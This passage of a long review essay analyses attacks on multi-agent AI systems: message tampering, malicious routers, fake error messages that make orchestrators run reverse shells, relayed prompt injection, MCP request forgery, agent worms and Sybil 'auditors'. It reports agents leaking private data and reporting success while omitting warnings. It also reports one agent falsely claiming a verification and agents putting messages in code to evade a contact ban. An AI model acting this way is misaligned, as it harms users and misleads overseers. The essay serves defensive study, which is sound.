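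They also ran MetaGPT on Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's commercial service. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 90% of tasks on one programming benchmark and 100% on the other. MIRROR again reduced this to 0%, while the judge only partly helped. The judge used 35 times as many tokens as the undefended system. MIRROR used no extra tokens, since it copies a message after the model has written it. It does need more bandwidth, since a 10,000-byte message would take about 30,000 bytes over five routes. It also adds a delay, which the team did not measure.

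The 0% follows from the design as long as Alice controls fewer than half of the routes. In a test on AutoGen, the attack's success rate stayed at 0% with up to two compromised routes and rose to 100% with three, as expected. Lun and colleagues present this only as a check that their software works. They did not test MAST, but its small edits should do no better, because changing one word changes the digest.

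A judge may notice a harmful request even if Charlie wrote it, but MIRROR assumes that both endpoints are honest, so it will deliver whatever a compromised Charlie sends.

The experiment did not test the most important assumption, that the routes are independent. All the routes were parallel requests within one program and shared one backend, so in a real deployment a single break-in would have compromised them all. The team also did not compare MIRROR with end-to-end signatures. They accept that signatures are stronger, because Bob could detect a change on a single route without a majority, and recommend them wherever the keys are already in place.

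In a real deployment, a gateway that harmlessly reformats a message would change its digest, so digests from honest routes could differ. MIRROR also doesn't keep messages confidential. With full copies on three routes, as many as three gateways could read a salary list that would otherwise pass through one.

Xie and colleagues propose AEGIS, which protects a single router instead. The part of the router that handles readable text runs in an enclave, an area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Before sending the message, the sender's software checks which program the enclave is running. This adds about six milliseconds per request, but the sender has to trust the chip maker, and someone has to audit the program.

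### How realistic the attacker is

These experiments give the attacker access to the messages, which would be hard to get in many systems. Yan and colleagues note that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly run in native code, where agents typically communicate through function calls or between processes. Someone who can alter a function call already controls much of the machine and has little need to craft altered messages. If the agents run on separate machines, a direct TLS connection should also prevent an eavesdropper on the network from reading or changing their messages.

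Gateways and other services that pass messages on could also alter them. Vendors offer gateways for traffic between agents, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* describes, but the evidence of abuse comes from routers between agents and models. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers. Nine of them, one paid and eight free, injected malicious code into responses, and two used triggers to avoid detection. Seventeen touched login credentials that the researchers had planted as bait.

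Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later reported more reassuring results in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They checked 20 services that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses, although four services returned tool calls that the researchers had told them to disable. The 20 services had English interfaces and took credit cards or PayPal, whereas Liu and colleagues bought routers on marketplaces such as Taobao and collected free ones from public communities. Wu and colleagues also sent only harmless, standalone requests, so they could have missed a router that attacks only under certain conditions.

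An honest operator can also lose control of a gateway. In March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, that stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*). An attacker with that access could probably have altered messages too.

The position is therefore realistic for anyone who runs or breaks into a gateway, but much less realistic for an outsider on the network. An attacker who controls the router to Bob's model also has more power than the attacker in these experiments. Each request to the model contains Bob's context, including Charlie's message, so the router can change that message after MIRROR has verified it. The router can also change the model's reply, in which case the attacker doesn't need to persuade the model. When Fu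 and colleagues inserted malicious tool calls into replies to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, none of the four agents stopped any of the attacks without added defences.

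## Instructions that reach a privileged agent through a trusted one

Alice doesn't need to control a gateway if an honest agent will deliver her instruction. In many systems, one agent reads outside material, another runs code or changes records, and an orchestrator assigns tasks and acts on the agents' reports. If Alice can write something that makes an honest report lead to a harmful order, every message still comes from its stated sender and arrives unaltered, so neither a check on senders nor a scheme like MIRROR would stop that order.

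### A false error message

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, call this attack control-flow hijacking, because it changes which agent acts next and what that agent does. They distinguish data, such as the contents of a file, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports, which an orchestrator uses to choose its next step. The attack makes a file's contents look like metadata. The simplest version goes like this:

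1. A user asks the system to show the contents of a text file, perhaps an attachment that Alice emailed.
2. The orchestrator tells a file-reading agent to open it.
3. The file contains a false security error, which claims that the reader lacks permission and has to run the file as a program to get access. Malicious code follows.
4. The file agent returns this text to the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator looks for a way around the error and tells a code-running agent to run the file.
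6. The code opens a reverse shell, a connection from the user's computer through which Alice can type commands on it.

The apparent source of the text changes along the way:

| Who acts | What it acts on | Apparent source | Actual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| File agent | An order to read a file | The orchestrator | The orchestrator, for the user |
| Orchestrator | A report that the file has to run as a program | The file agent, passing on an error from the computer | Alice |
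| Code agent | An order to run the file | The orchestrator | The orchestrator, because of Alice's text |

The file agent's report is accurate, since the file does contain that text. The orchestrator makes the mistake in step 5, but the same behaviour is usually useful. Real files sometimes fail to open, and an orchestrator that tries another way gets more done than one that stops. The code agent is even less likely to detect the attack, because its job is to carry out the orchestrator's instructions. Triedman and colleagues call the attack a case of the confused deputy.

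### Success rates by framework and model

The team tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, mostly with default settings. They used three of AutoGen's methods for choosing the next agent. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that keeps a written record of the task, Selector has an orchestrator that keeps no such record, and round-robin calls the agents in a fixed order.

In the main test, the user asked about a web page. On AutoGen and MetaGPT, the page told the system to download a file and view it, and the file contained the false error. On Crew AI, the page told the system to download a program and run it. The team combined three wordings of the error with two wordings of the user's request and made ten attempts with each combination. They had altered the code agent so that it wrote a marker to a file at the moment when it would have run the malicious code. These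 are the success rates:

| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, round-robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper's headline figure is 45% to 64%, averaged across models, but it doesn't match the individual rates. For round-robin, the published average is 58%, which is lower than all four rates in the row. The paper probably swapped two sets of AutoGen averages. Those listed for the web attack match the individual rates for another test, in which the false error was in a file already on the user's computer, and those listed for that test match the web rates. The averages calculated from the individual rates range from about 49% on MetaGPT to 77%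 on AutoGen with round-robin.

Success rates also depended on how the attack was delivered. On MetaGPT, the attack from a local file succeeded at most 8% of the time with any model. On AutoGen, the attack succeeded 19% to 22% of the time, averaged across models, when a single page held both the false error and the code. It succeeded 27% to 36% of the time when a page showed the text only as a screenshot, so a filter that checks only a page's text would miss a working attack.

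The high rates for round-robin are a little surprising, because no orchestrator decides to call the code agent, which runs when its turn comes. Each agent can see part of what the others have done, so the code agent may have acted directly on the file agent's report. If so, a trusted agent's report in a shared history is enough for the attack to work, without redirecting the system.

Many operators run such systems in a container, which isolates them from the rest of the computer. To see what an attacker could still gain, the team tried to make Crew AI collect personal details about the user from its own data sources, download a script and send the details out. With GPT-4o in every role, this worked 37% of the time when the attack came from a local file and 27% when it came from a web page. The rates are probably lower because the attack takes several steps, each of which can fail.

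### Direct requests and older injections

Triedman and colleagues also openly asked the systems to run the malicious code. GPT-4o never ran it and refused outright 72% of the time. GPT-4o mini ran it 6% of the time. The two Gemini models never refused and ran it in 37% and 41% of attempts. Three injection templates from earlier research succeeded at most 1% of the time on the orchestrators where the team tried them.

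GPT-4o ran reverse shells in 58% to 90% of the web attacks, even though a developer who had tested it with open requests would have concluded that it doesn't run them.

The comparison provides less evidence about the reason, because the open request and the false error differ in wording as well as in source. The request describes what the code is for, whereas the error presents it as a way to read a file. Three older templates are also a small sample of what a determined attacker could write. Triedman and colleagues regard their attack as distinct from indirect prompt injection because it targets the coordination between agents and not a single agent's reasoning, but it still meets Siu and colleagues' definition of an indirect injection. The difference matters in practice because testing each agent on its own can miss the attack, since no single agent has to do anything that looks wrong given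 the information it has.

### Warnings that did not reach the orchestrator

In several runs on Crew AI, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it. But it reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the problem, and the orchestrator ordered it to run the code.

In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file agent then wrote a reverse shell, with a comment saying it was a dangerous example that nobody should execute, and the code-running agent executed it. In another run, the user asked only about a harmless file. The system described that file, then explored the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

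These are anecdotes from the logs, and the team gives no count for most of them. They do show why safety training for each agent may not make the whole system safe. A refusal stops only the agent that refuses, and the orchestrator may treat it as an error to work around. A warning has an effect only if it appears in the report that the orchestrator reads, or if ordinary software stops the task when any agent raises one.

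All four models in these tests date from 2024, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so the exact rates are out of date. But He and colleagues still found the weakness in 2026, when a Codex sub-agent started the server that Codex itself had refused to start.

Triedman and colleagues list possible defences, such as training models to rank instructions and checking tool calls before they run, but did not test any. They warn that a defence might also block the adaptive behaviour that makes these systems useful. IsolateGPT should resist the simplest version of the attack, because a fixed plan to display a file has no step for running it. But IsolateGPT would have trouble when a real error requires a change of plan.

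### What the 82.4% figure counts

In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to get agents with command-line access to install malware that would give an attacker remote control of the machine. Discussions of trust between agents often rely on three figures from the paper's first version: 41.2% for direct requests, 52.9% for poisoned documents and 82.4% for requests from another agent.

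In the direct test, the user gave the agent the text of a document containing a malicious command. In the document test, the agent searched a collection of documents to answer an ordinary question, and one of them contained the same command in tiny white letters on a white background. In the peer test, one agent read the document containing the command and passed the command to a second agent that could run it.

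The percentages are shares of the 17 models tested. Seven models installed the malware in the direct test, nine in the document test and 14 in the peer test. The first version doesn't support the claim that a given request has an 82.4% chance of succeeding. Its tables also give different counts for the direct test, with seven vulnerable models in one and six, which would be 35.3%, in another.

A revised version tests 18 models, with six prompts for each model and route, and the headline figures are much higher. A model counts as vulnerable if any of the six prompts worked. The revised paper also lists the result for every prompt, which makes it possible to count all 108 combinations of model and prompt:

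| Route | Models, first version | Models, revised version | Prompts, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74.1%) |
| Poisoned document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58.3%) |
| Request from a peer | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81.5%) |

The attacker had more tries at each model in the revision, so the rise from 82.4% to 100% doesn't mean that models became more trusting. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model to resist all three routes in the first version. In the revision it counts as vulnerable to all three, although only one of the six direct prompts and one of the six document prompts worked on it.

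The first version ranked direct requests as the least effective route, followed by documents and then peers. In the revised data, documents are the least effective, and the gap between peers and direct requests is about seven percentage points. More prompts worked through a peer than directly on six models, fewer did on five, and the number was the same on seven.

The largest increases were in models that resisted direct requests well, since models that resisted them poorly had little room to get worse. Llama 4 ran the malware for none of the six direct prompts but for four of the six that came through a peer. The number rose from two to five for Claude Opus 4, from one to four for Claude Sonnet 4, and from three to five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six prompts per model is a small sample, but the results fit what Triedman's team saw with GPT-4o.

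### Whether models trust other agents more than people

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models judge an instruction by its source rather than its content, and that they apply looser rules to other agents than to humans. The experiment can't establish this because it changed several other things along with the source.

Direct prompts and poisoned documents surrounded the command with text that ought to look suspicious. One version replaced letters with numbers and insisted on immediate execution without confirmation, and the other told the model to ignore what it knew. The first agent left all of this out when it forwarded the command, so the second agent received only the command itself. A model that screens for manipulative language would be more likely to catch the original than the forwarded version, regardless of who sent them.

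The developer's instructions also changed. The second agent's system prompt said that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. In the direct test in the first version of the study, the user asked the model to check whether the text was malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe, so it is not surprising that the model was more cautious in that test.

Some results suggest an explanation other than trust. Llama 3.3 identified three of the six direct prompts as malicious but still ran the malware for all three. Lupinacci and colleagues themselves suggest that agents often execute a command simply because they have a tool that can do it.

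In the revised version, three models also had a more limited tool, meant only to test the connection to a network address. An attacker could still add a second command after the address. This worked through direct requests and documents but failed every time through a peer agent, because the models took only the address from the peer's message. The tool made more difference than the sender, since the peer attack worked on all three models when they had a file-search tool whose normal options can start other programs.

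The message's role may also matter. If a forwarded task arrives as a user message, as in He and colleagues' coding agents, a sub-agent that obeys it may have no special trust in agents.

A fair test would give a model the same sentence in the same role, under the same system prompt, and change only the stated sender. Neither Triedman's team nor Lupinacci's did this. Their results support a narrower claim, that instructions which fail when an attacker sends them directly often succeed after another agent passes them on. If rewording and roles explain most of this difference, keeping a record of where each request began would help more than telling models to be suspicious of other agents.

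### Agents that recruit each other in ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle support requests and other internal work. Its AI product, Now Assist, lets agents discover other agents and ask them for help. In late 2025, researchers at AppOmni, which sells security software for cloud services, found that an attacker could exploit this. They call the method second-order prompt injection because the agent that reads the attacker's text brings in another agent to carry out the attack.

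TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* explains that an agent with few privileges can recruit one with more. In the salary example, Charlie might be able to read support tickets but not payroll records. If Alice writes a ticket that makes Charlie look for help, and Charlie can find Bob, Charlie's lack of access no longer protects the records. According to The Hacker News (2025), the possible results include copying corporate data to outsiders, changing records and gaining higher privileges.

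According to AppOmni, the attack can work even with Now Assist's protection features switched on. The weaknesses were in the configuration, including the choice of language model and a default that groups agents into teams. Aaron Costello, who leads AppOmni's research on this kind of software, told The Hacker News that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" and that the agents behave as their default options specify.

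If Costello is right, an operator can't just wait for a patch. AppOmni advises operators to require human supervision of agents' actions, disable settings that let agents override it, separate agents by duty, and monitor them. The company sells a monitoring product, so it has an interest in the last recommendation, but an operator can follow the others without buying anything. Separating agents by duty addresses the problem most directly, because a ticket can't cause Charlie to recruit Bob if Charlie can't discover him. The operator then has to decide in advance which agents need to work together, and loses some of the convenience of automatic discovery.

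### Protocol pivoting

In October 2026, several news outlets covered reports by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, about an attack he calls protocol pivoting. In this attack, a hostile instruction enters through one system, an agent passes it on as an ordinary task, and the next system accepts it because it comes from inside the organisation. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, compares this to a company where one employee receives a false order and colleagues who trust each other pass it on.

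The flaws that organisations fixed are more specific and concern servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that each server took all or part of an address from an agent and sent a request there without checking where it led. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. Alice can't reach the firm's internal payroll service from outside, but a server on the firm's network may be able to, so she only needs to influence the address that an agent gives that server.

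Of the flaws with published severity scores, the one in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases scored highest, at 8.0 out of 10. A crafted value could send the tool's requests to internal addresses, and the tool followed redirects without checking their destination. Google's fix adds lists of allowed and blocked addresses. It also guards against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name points to a harmless address during the check and an internal one afterwards.

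JPMorgan Chase had a server with two tools that fetched documents. One checked the address against a list of permitted sites, but the other would fetch from any address. Mohiuddin rates that flaw as medium severity and reports that the bank has fixed it. Weaviate, a database company, now limits the affected setting to Google's own servers. Stanciuc reports that France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang also made fixes. According to Infobae, a flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7 scored only 2.7. Rapid7 has fixed it too.

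In May, Mohiuddin had predicted that teams with no shared code would keep making this mistake, because the problem lay in how people build such servers. The JPMorgan case supports him fairly well. The bank had adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so the bank's server did not inherit the flaw. But Mohiuddin was looking for this particular mistake, and we can't tell how common it is from the places where he found it without also knowing how many servers he checked.

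Markus Vervier, of the security company X41 D-Sec, objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). This seems right about how the attack begins, but passing through a second agent or protocol lets Alice reach more places.

The objection applies less well to the repaired flaws, because they are in ordinary server code. Google's address check works the same way whether a web page misled the agent, another agent forwarded the request or a dishonest user typed it. The check doesn't make the agent harder to mislead, and a model immune to injection would still leave the server vulnerable to anyone else who could choose the address. Prompt injection and request forgery are both old problems, and the new name mainly describes attacks that combine them.

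The reports are also weak evidence that agents trust each other too much. A server that fetches an address need not contain a language model, so the failure at that point is a missing check in the code. Infobae's recommendation to treat every instruction from a model to a tool as if it came from a potentially dangerous outsider therefore makes sense. The server cannot determine who originated a request, but it can block all requests to the payroll service.

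Some operators had not yet added such a check. According to Mohiuddin, as reported in Stanciuc, five servers run by the US federal government still had unresolved findings in early October, including one that handles veterans' claims.

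## Honest agents used as intermediaries in a live network

The attacks on orchestrators targeted systems that researchers had built for one user, with one agent directing the rest. When agents belong to different people, no single agent directs the others, and any agent can send another a request. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes how a team exploited this on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents.

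Each agent acted for a human principal, and one person could have several agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, with differing instructions and memories. A timer activated each one every few minutes, so it could act without a request from anyone. The agents posted in a public forum, sent direct messages, scheduled meetings, paid each other and traded in a marketplace. By the time of the attacks, they had been conversing for weeks, and many had built relationships and a reputation.

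The platform already had some guardrails. Agents voted each other's posts up or down, and an agent with a low score lost access to certain tools. The platform also limited tool use and made agents wait 30 minutes between posts. These rules restrict how much an agent does and discourage unpopular behaviour, but they don't establish who it is acting for.

### An onboarding buddy

In the experiment closest to the salary example, the team also calls the attacker Alice, the intermediary Charlie and the target Bob. Bob's principal had entrusted him with details of a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. Alice wanted this information without contacting Bob or his principal. The attack went like this:

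1. Alice sent Charlie one direct message. It told him that he was Bob's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about Bob's set-up and report back.
2. Charlie wrote to Bob in his own words. He introduced himself as the buddy, said he wanted to be useful, and asked what Bob's user hoped to do with him and whether there had been any friction so far.
3. Over five messages, Bob disclosed the accommodation, the medical schedule, the pharmacy and the emergency contact.
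4. Charlie passed the answers to Alice.

Alice had no authority to give Charlie this job, and he did not check whether she had. His own principal didn't know that he had taken it on. The opening questions that Microsoft Research quotes do not mention health, so a filter for medical data requests would have let them through.

The team saw similar behaviour elsewhere on the platform. Agents sent the attacker summaries of other agents' private messages, in one case within seconds. Some also forwarded made-up security alerts to their own principals, so the attacker reached people she had never contacted.

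### What the rewriting removed

Bob would have learned from Alice's message that a third party wanted the information. Charlie did not mention her in his message or say that he would report back to anyone. He began with "I've been paired with you as an onboarding buddy", which leaves out who paired them.

Charlie may not have meant to hide anything. He turned Alice's blunt order into a friendly introduction, and that task gives a model no particular reason to mention who assigned it. His wording was also more persuasive than hers. Bob could have asked who had paired them, and Charlie might well have named Alice, but the published account includes no such question.

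Authenticating Charlie would not have helped, because he really was the sender, and neither would sending his message by several routes.

Hardy's compiler had a licence that its user lacked, but Charlie had no special right to Bob's data. He contributed a different name and a believable manner to the attack. A rule about permissions might still have helped. If ordinary software had stopped Bob from giving anyone medical details without his principal's approval, the attack would have failed no matter who asked or how politely.

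The experiment shows that an intermediary can hide Alice's involvement from Bob, but not that Alice needed Charlie to get the data. Microsoft Research does not report Alice asking Bob the same questions under her own name, and he might have answered her too.

### A message that forwards itself

A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine by exploiting software flaws. The team produced the same effect with agents that follow a peer's instructions and forward messages. Two earlier attack frameworks, Prompt Infection and ClawWorm, spread prompts among cooperating agents in experiments.

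The attacker sent one agent a message framed as a relay game, asking it to fetch private data from its principal's wallet, send the data back, and forward the instructions to another agent chosen from the platform's directory. All six agents in the test group did so. Because each agent chose the next target, the attacker did not have to plan a path or send anything more.

After six hops the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for over twelve minutes. The loop took more than 100 model calls, which the platform charged to the victims' principals. It would have been harmful even without the leak, because it used up part of the agents' tool budgets and may have kept them from other work.

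The existing limits on tool use eventually stopped the message, but only after all six agents had disclosed their data. The 30-minute wait did not slow the message, probably because the wait applied to forum posts and the message travelled directly between agents.

Unlike Charlie's request, a worm has the weakness that its forwarding instructions must survive every hop. If an agent's copy omits them, the chain ends. The copies therefore share a feature that software can look for. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which tests self-spreading content among OpenClaw assistants, even a generic classifier perfectly separated infected memories from clean ones. However, the researchers did not design the content to evade such a classifier, and an attacker who knew about it might write something less conspicuous.

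### Three auditors who vouched for one another

The team used a Sybil attack, in which one person operates several false identities, to exploit the normally good practice of checking with a second source. They registered three accounts with official-sounding names through the standard process. Each account told the victim agent about the same made-up audit in different words and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. If the victim asked one of them, the attacker replied.

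Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged direct messages with, a summary of each thread, timestamps and message counts. Another worked through the attacker's checklist and disclosed its earlier dealings. A third ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt. The third case may be the most serious, because the text would keep influencing the agent after the conversation ended, as the edits to Ash's files did.

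One agent reported that it had completed the verification, but the system logs did not support this. A principal who relied on the agent's report would have been misled.

An attacker can sometimes produce agreement without false accounts. In another experiment, the attacker got a reputable agent to post a warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 comments from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented supporting evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. The posting agent's principal had neither written nor approved the warning, and nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker.

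The two experiments call for different checks. If Bob could see that one person had registered all three auditors, he would know he had only one source. As far as the published description shows, the 42 commenters had separate accounts and mostly separate owners, so checking who registered them would not reveal that their comments all went back to a single false claim.

### Which of these are relays

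The onboarding attack is a relay attack because a request and its reply passed through an honest agent. Unlike in Lowe's attack, the change of wording on the way helped the attacker. The accusation in the forum was also relayed, in this case to a whole community.

The self-forwarding message was a relay repeated at every hop, with each agent serving as both victim and messenger. The attacker gained nothing when the first agent's own words came back to it, because that agent had already disclosed its data on the first pass, so the message's return is only a little like a reflection.

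Captured verification comes closer to a reflection attack. In both, the target accepts an answer that does not prove what the question was meant to establish. But Mitchell's attacker had to get the answer from the target itself, whereas the false auditors could just answer "yes". Adding the responder's name to the answer would not help here, because the three accounts gave their real account names. Bob needed to ask someone Alice had not suggested, such as his principal or the platform's operator.

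A stricter form of reflection among agents would use the reply to carry out the attack. Alice would write to Charlie in Bob's name, and Charlie would reply to Bob. For example, she might ask, as Bob, which salary files the accounts department still needs. Bob would then receive an authentic message from Charlie listing the files, and he might take it for a request and send them. Alice wouldn't see the files, so the attack would suit someone who wants to cause an action, not read a secret. Microsoft Research did not test this attack, which would require a forged sender. The attacker in these experiments used her own accounts or persuaded other agents to act.

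### Agents that resisted

Some agents refused the auditors. One replied that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the approach social engineering by consensus. The published account does not include the number of agents that refused or the models they ran on.

A few agents also began to act as guards without instructions from their system prompts or principals to do so. One regularly posted warnings about suspicious content, though its prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data. Another wrote a manifesto about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents picked up the norm before anyone had attacked them.

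This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The team did not run the same attacks on a similar community without the manifesto, so something else may explain some of the refusals. For instance, agents that remembered an earlier attack might have refused the next one anyway.

The norm spread the same way as the false accusation, through popular posts that agents read and repeated. That process does not favour good advice over bad. In the accusation thread, one agent called the affair "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes. Since low scores restrict access to tools, the platform's reputation system could weaken the agents that object.

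### Eight simulated worlds

A larger experiment gives some idea of how far warnings protect a community. Emergence, a start-up whose software helps small businesses build AI applications, released the results of a simulation called Emergence World 2 on 15 September, according to Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*. The company set up eight worlds with ten agents each. According to *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, seven worlds each ran on a single model (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max or Mistral Medium 3.5), and the eighth mixed models.

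The agents worked, earned a digital currency, voted on laws and kept long-term memories, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Most worlds ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21. The Grok world ended on the fourth day, when all its agents had run out of energy.

Between days four and seven, the researchers attacked the agents in three waves. The first was a message from an unknown sender that linked to a malicious page. The second was similar but was presented as coming from another resident. The third put the malicious instructions in the message itself, so the agent did not have to open a link.

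In all seven worlds that lasted long enough to face this attack, agents recognised the threat and warned the others. Some still kept interacting with the malicious content, and a few saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried the link again about 46 hours after the attack ended. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* notes that a check right after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over.

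On day ten, every agent saw a forged memo from the world's administrator, which claimed that people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including this world. In none of the worlds did agents verify the memo before some of them began to act on it:

| World | Response to the forged memo |
|---|---|
| Gemini | Passed an act to preserve its legacy within 78 minutes, then more constitutional amendments over five days, including one that abolished the central bank |
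| DeepSeek | Some agents checked the claim and published a refutation after 2 hours 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating |
| Claude | Agents publicly refuted the claim after two days |

These attacks began with a forged sender, so they test something different from the onboarding attack, but the second stage was similar. Agents passed on the memo's claim as fact, and a resident who heard it from a neighbour got it from an honest messenger. DeepSeek's refutation shows that agents could have checked the claim, and that a correction doesn't reach everyone who has heard the original.

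The forged memo was probably a harder test than most real attackers could set, because the researchers controlled the simulation and could show it to every agent at once. An outsider could do that only by breaking into the administrator's channel.

Warnings also had different effects in the two studies. At Microsoft, agents that had read the manifesto refused attacks that used to work. In the simulated worlds, agents could give a correct warning and then do what they had warned against, so the number of warnings is a poor measure of safety. The refusals at Microsoft would be stronger evidence if the team had reported how many there were and how long agents kept refusing.

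Neither study is conclusive. Emergence ran each world only once, and its researchers caution that the results don't show how often such behaviour occurs. The difference between 78 minutes in one world and two days in another may be weak evidence of any difference between Gemini and Claude. Emergence also has an interest in the outcome, because it promotes a method that would require agents to prove mathematically that an action is safe before they take it.

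### Limits on hops, checks on independence and logs

Microsoft Research proposes several defences but has not tested them. A platform could limit how many times agents pass a message on, limit how fast they send messages, quarantine suspected worms, check whether sources are independent and keep records of which agent said what to whom. How well each might work can be inferred from the attacks:

| Measure | Self-forwarding message | Onboarding buddy | False auditors |
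|---|---|---|---|
| Hop limit | Ends the chain early | Works only if it forbids all forwarding | No effect |
| Rate limit | Slows the spread | Little effect on a handful of messages | Might flag three messages in eight seconds |
| Independence check | No effect | No effect | Could link the three accounts |
| Message log | Shows the path | Shows Alice's order and Charlie's questions | Shows three versions of one story |

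A hop limit of three would have restricted the relay game to three agents, since each agent forwarded it to only one other. If a message asked every recipient to forward it to three more, the same limit would let it reach 13 agents (1 + 3 + 9). The attacker could also reach more agents by starting several chains.

The onboarding attack needed only two hops, from Alice to Charlie and from Charlie to Bob. A hop limit low enough to stop it would also stop ordinary delegation. The software would also have to recognise Charlie's message as a continuation of Alice's, because a counter on her message does not carry over to a new one that Charlie writes. If every message instead inherited the highest count of anything its author had recently read, everything an always-on agent sent would soon reach the limit.

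Message logs look more promising here, because the platform's operator can see both conversations. Charlie's questions had little in common with Alice's order, but Bob's answers contained facts such as the name of a pharmacy. If Charlie passed these on unchanged, software could match what Bob told Charlie with what Charlie told Alice. Unless the platform held messages until it had checked them, it would catch the leak only when the answers were already on their way to Alice. This method also needs one operator with the complete log, which nobody would have if Alice, Charlie and Bob used email accounts at three companies.

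People also have to understand the log. In the simulated worlds, agents developed their own jargon, and the share of messages that the researchers could not understand reached about 55% in the Gemini world, 50% in the GPT world and over 40% in the Claude world, according to La Nación. It mostly stayed below 5% with Qwen and Mistral. Agents in the Claude world, whom the researchers had forbidden to contact people outside, stopped using the word "contact" and put their messages in code, so a search of the log for that word would have missed those messages.

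Some of the jargon was more helpful. In the Claude world, agents used "name-first" 1,065 times, and it came to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's own name in front of it. In the mixed world, they used "cold read" 1,472 times for an independent check to settle a dispute. Agents can evidently develop habits of attribution and verification on their own. But agents in the mixed world did not resist all the attacks either, so having a word for independent checks does not guarantee that agents make them when they are needed.

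Microsoft Research recommends that agents require a stated reason before acting and not believe a claim just because several peers repeat it. The second rule directly addresses the false auditors. The first would have made little difference in these experiments, since Alice's pretext was a stated reason and Charlie passed it on to Bob. Bob would need a reason he can check with someone other than the agent who gives it. Microsoft Research also recommends that developers train models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted input. That might have stopped Charlie from accepting the job, but it would also make him less helpful to colleagues with honest requests.

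### Missing rates and newer tests

The Microsoft study consists of case studies. It gives no success rates or counts of failed attempts, and it does not separate its results by model, although GPT-4o is much older and weaker than the GPT-5 versions. In a follow-up from the same group, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) write that even GPT-5 struggled in the network and that single messages spread through more than 100 agents. The original account gives six agents and more than 100 model calls, so the follow-up's figure probably comes from the number of calls.

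All six agents obeyed and forwarded the message, but this result is consistent with a wide range of compliance rates, even assuming the team made only one attempt. If each agent independently had a probability p of obeying and forwarding the message, the chance of six in a row would be p⁶, or 53% for p = 0.9 and about 5% for p = 0.6.

Microsoft Research argues that nobody could reproduce these attacks by testing agents in isolation. That claim seems too strong for the onboarding attack. A tester could check separately whether Charlie accepts jobs from strangers and whether Bob tells a friendly colleague about his principal's health. But the tester would have to think of a message like the one Charlie wrote, which Charlie's own designers might not have expected.

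A stronger model may resist some of these attacks better. In an earlier marketplace experiment by the same group, injections that worked on GPT-4o and two small open models almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Huang and colleagues then used a model to generate about 30,000 strange negotiating tactics from Wikipedia articles, such as a buyer claiming that an international coffee treaty caps the price. Without the tactics, GPT-5.1 played 1,000 rounds against itself and always reached a deal that benefited both sides. With them, it sometimes sold at a loss. Huang and colleagues suspect that training covers tricks that fool people but not ones they would laugh at. A relay game that asks for wallet data may be a trick that training leaves out for this reason.

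More systematic tests have begun to appear. *CoSec* (2026), a benchmark for agents in communities, includes false claims that an owner has already approved a disclosure and attempts to gradually widen the group that receives a private note. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tests GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It runs each model twice in each of 36 simulated communities, starting each run with a single infected file, and estimates the probability that the content survives from one hop to the next. This probability is the p in the calculation above, which the Microsoft study leaves unknown.

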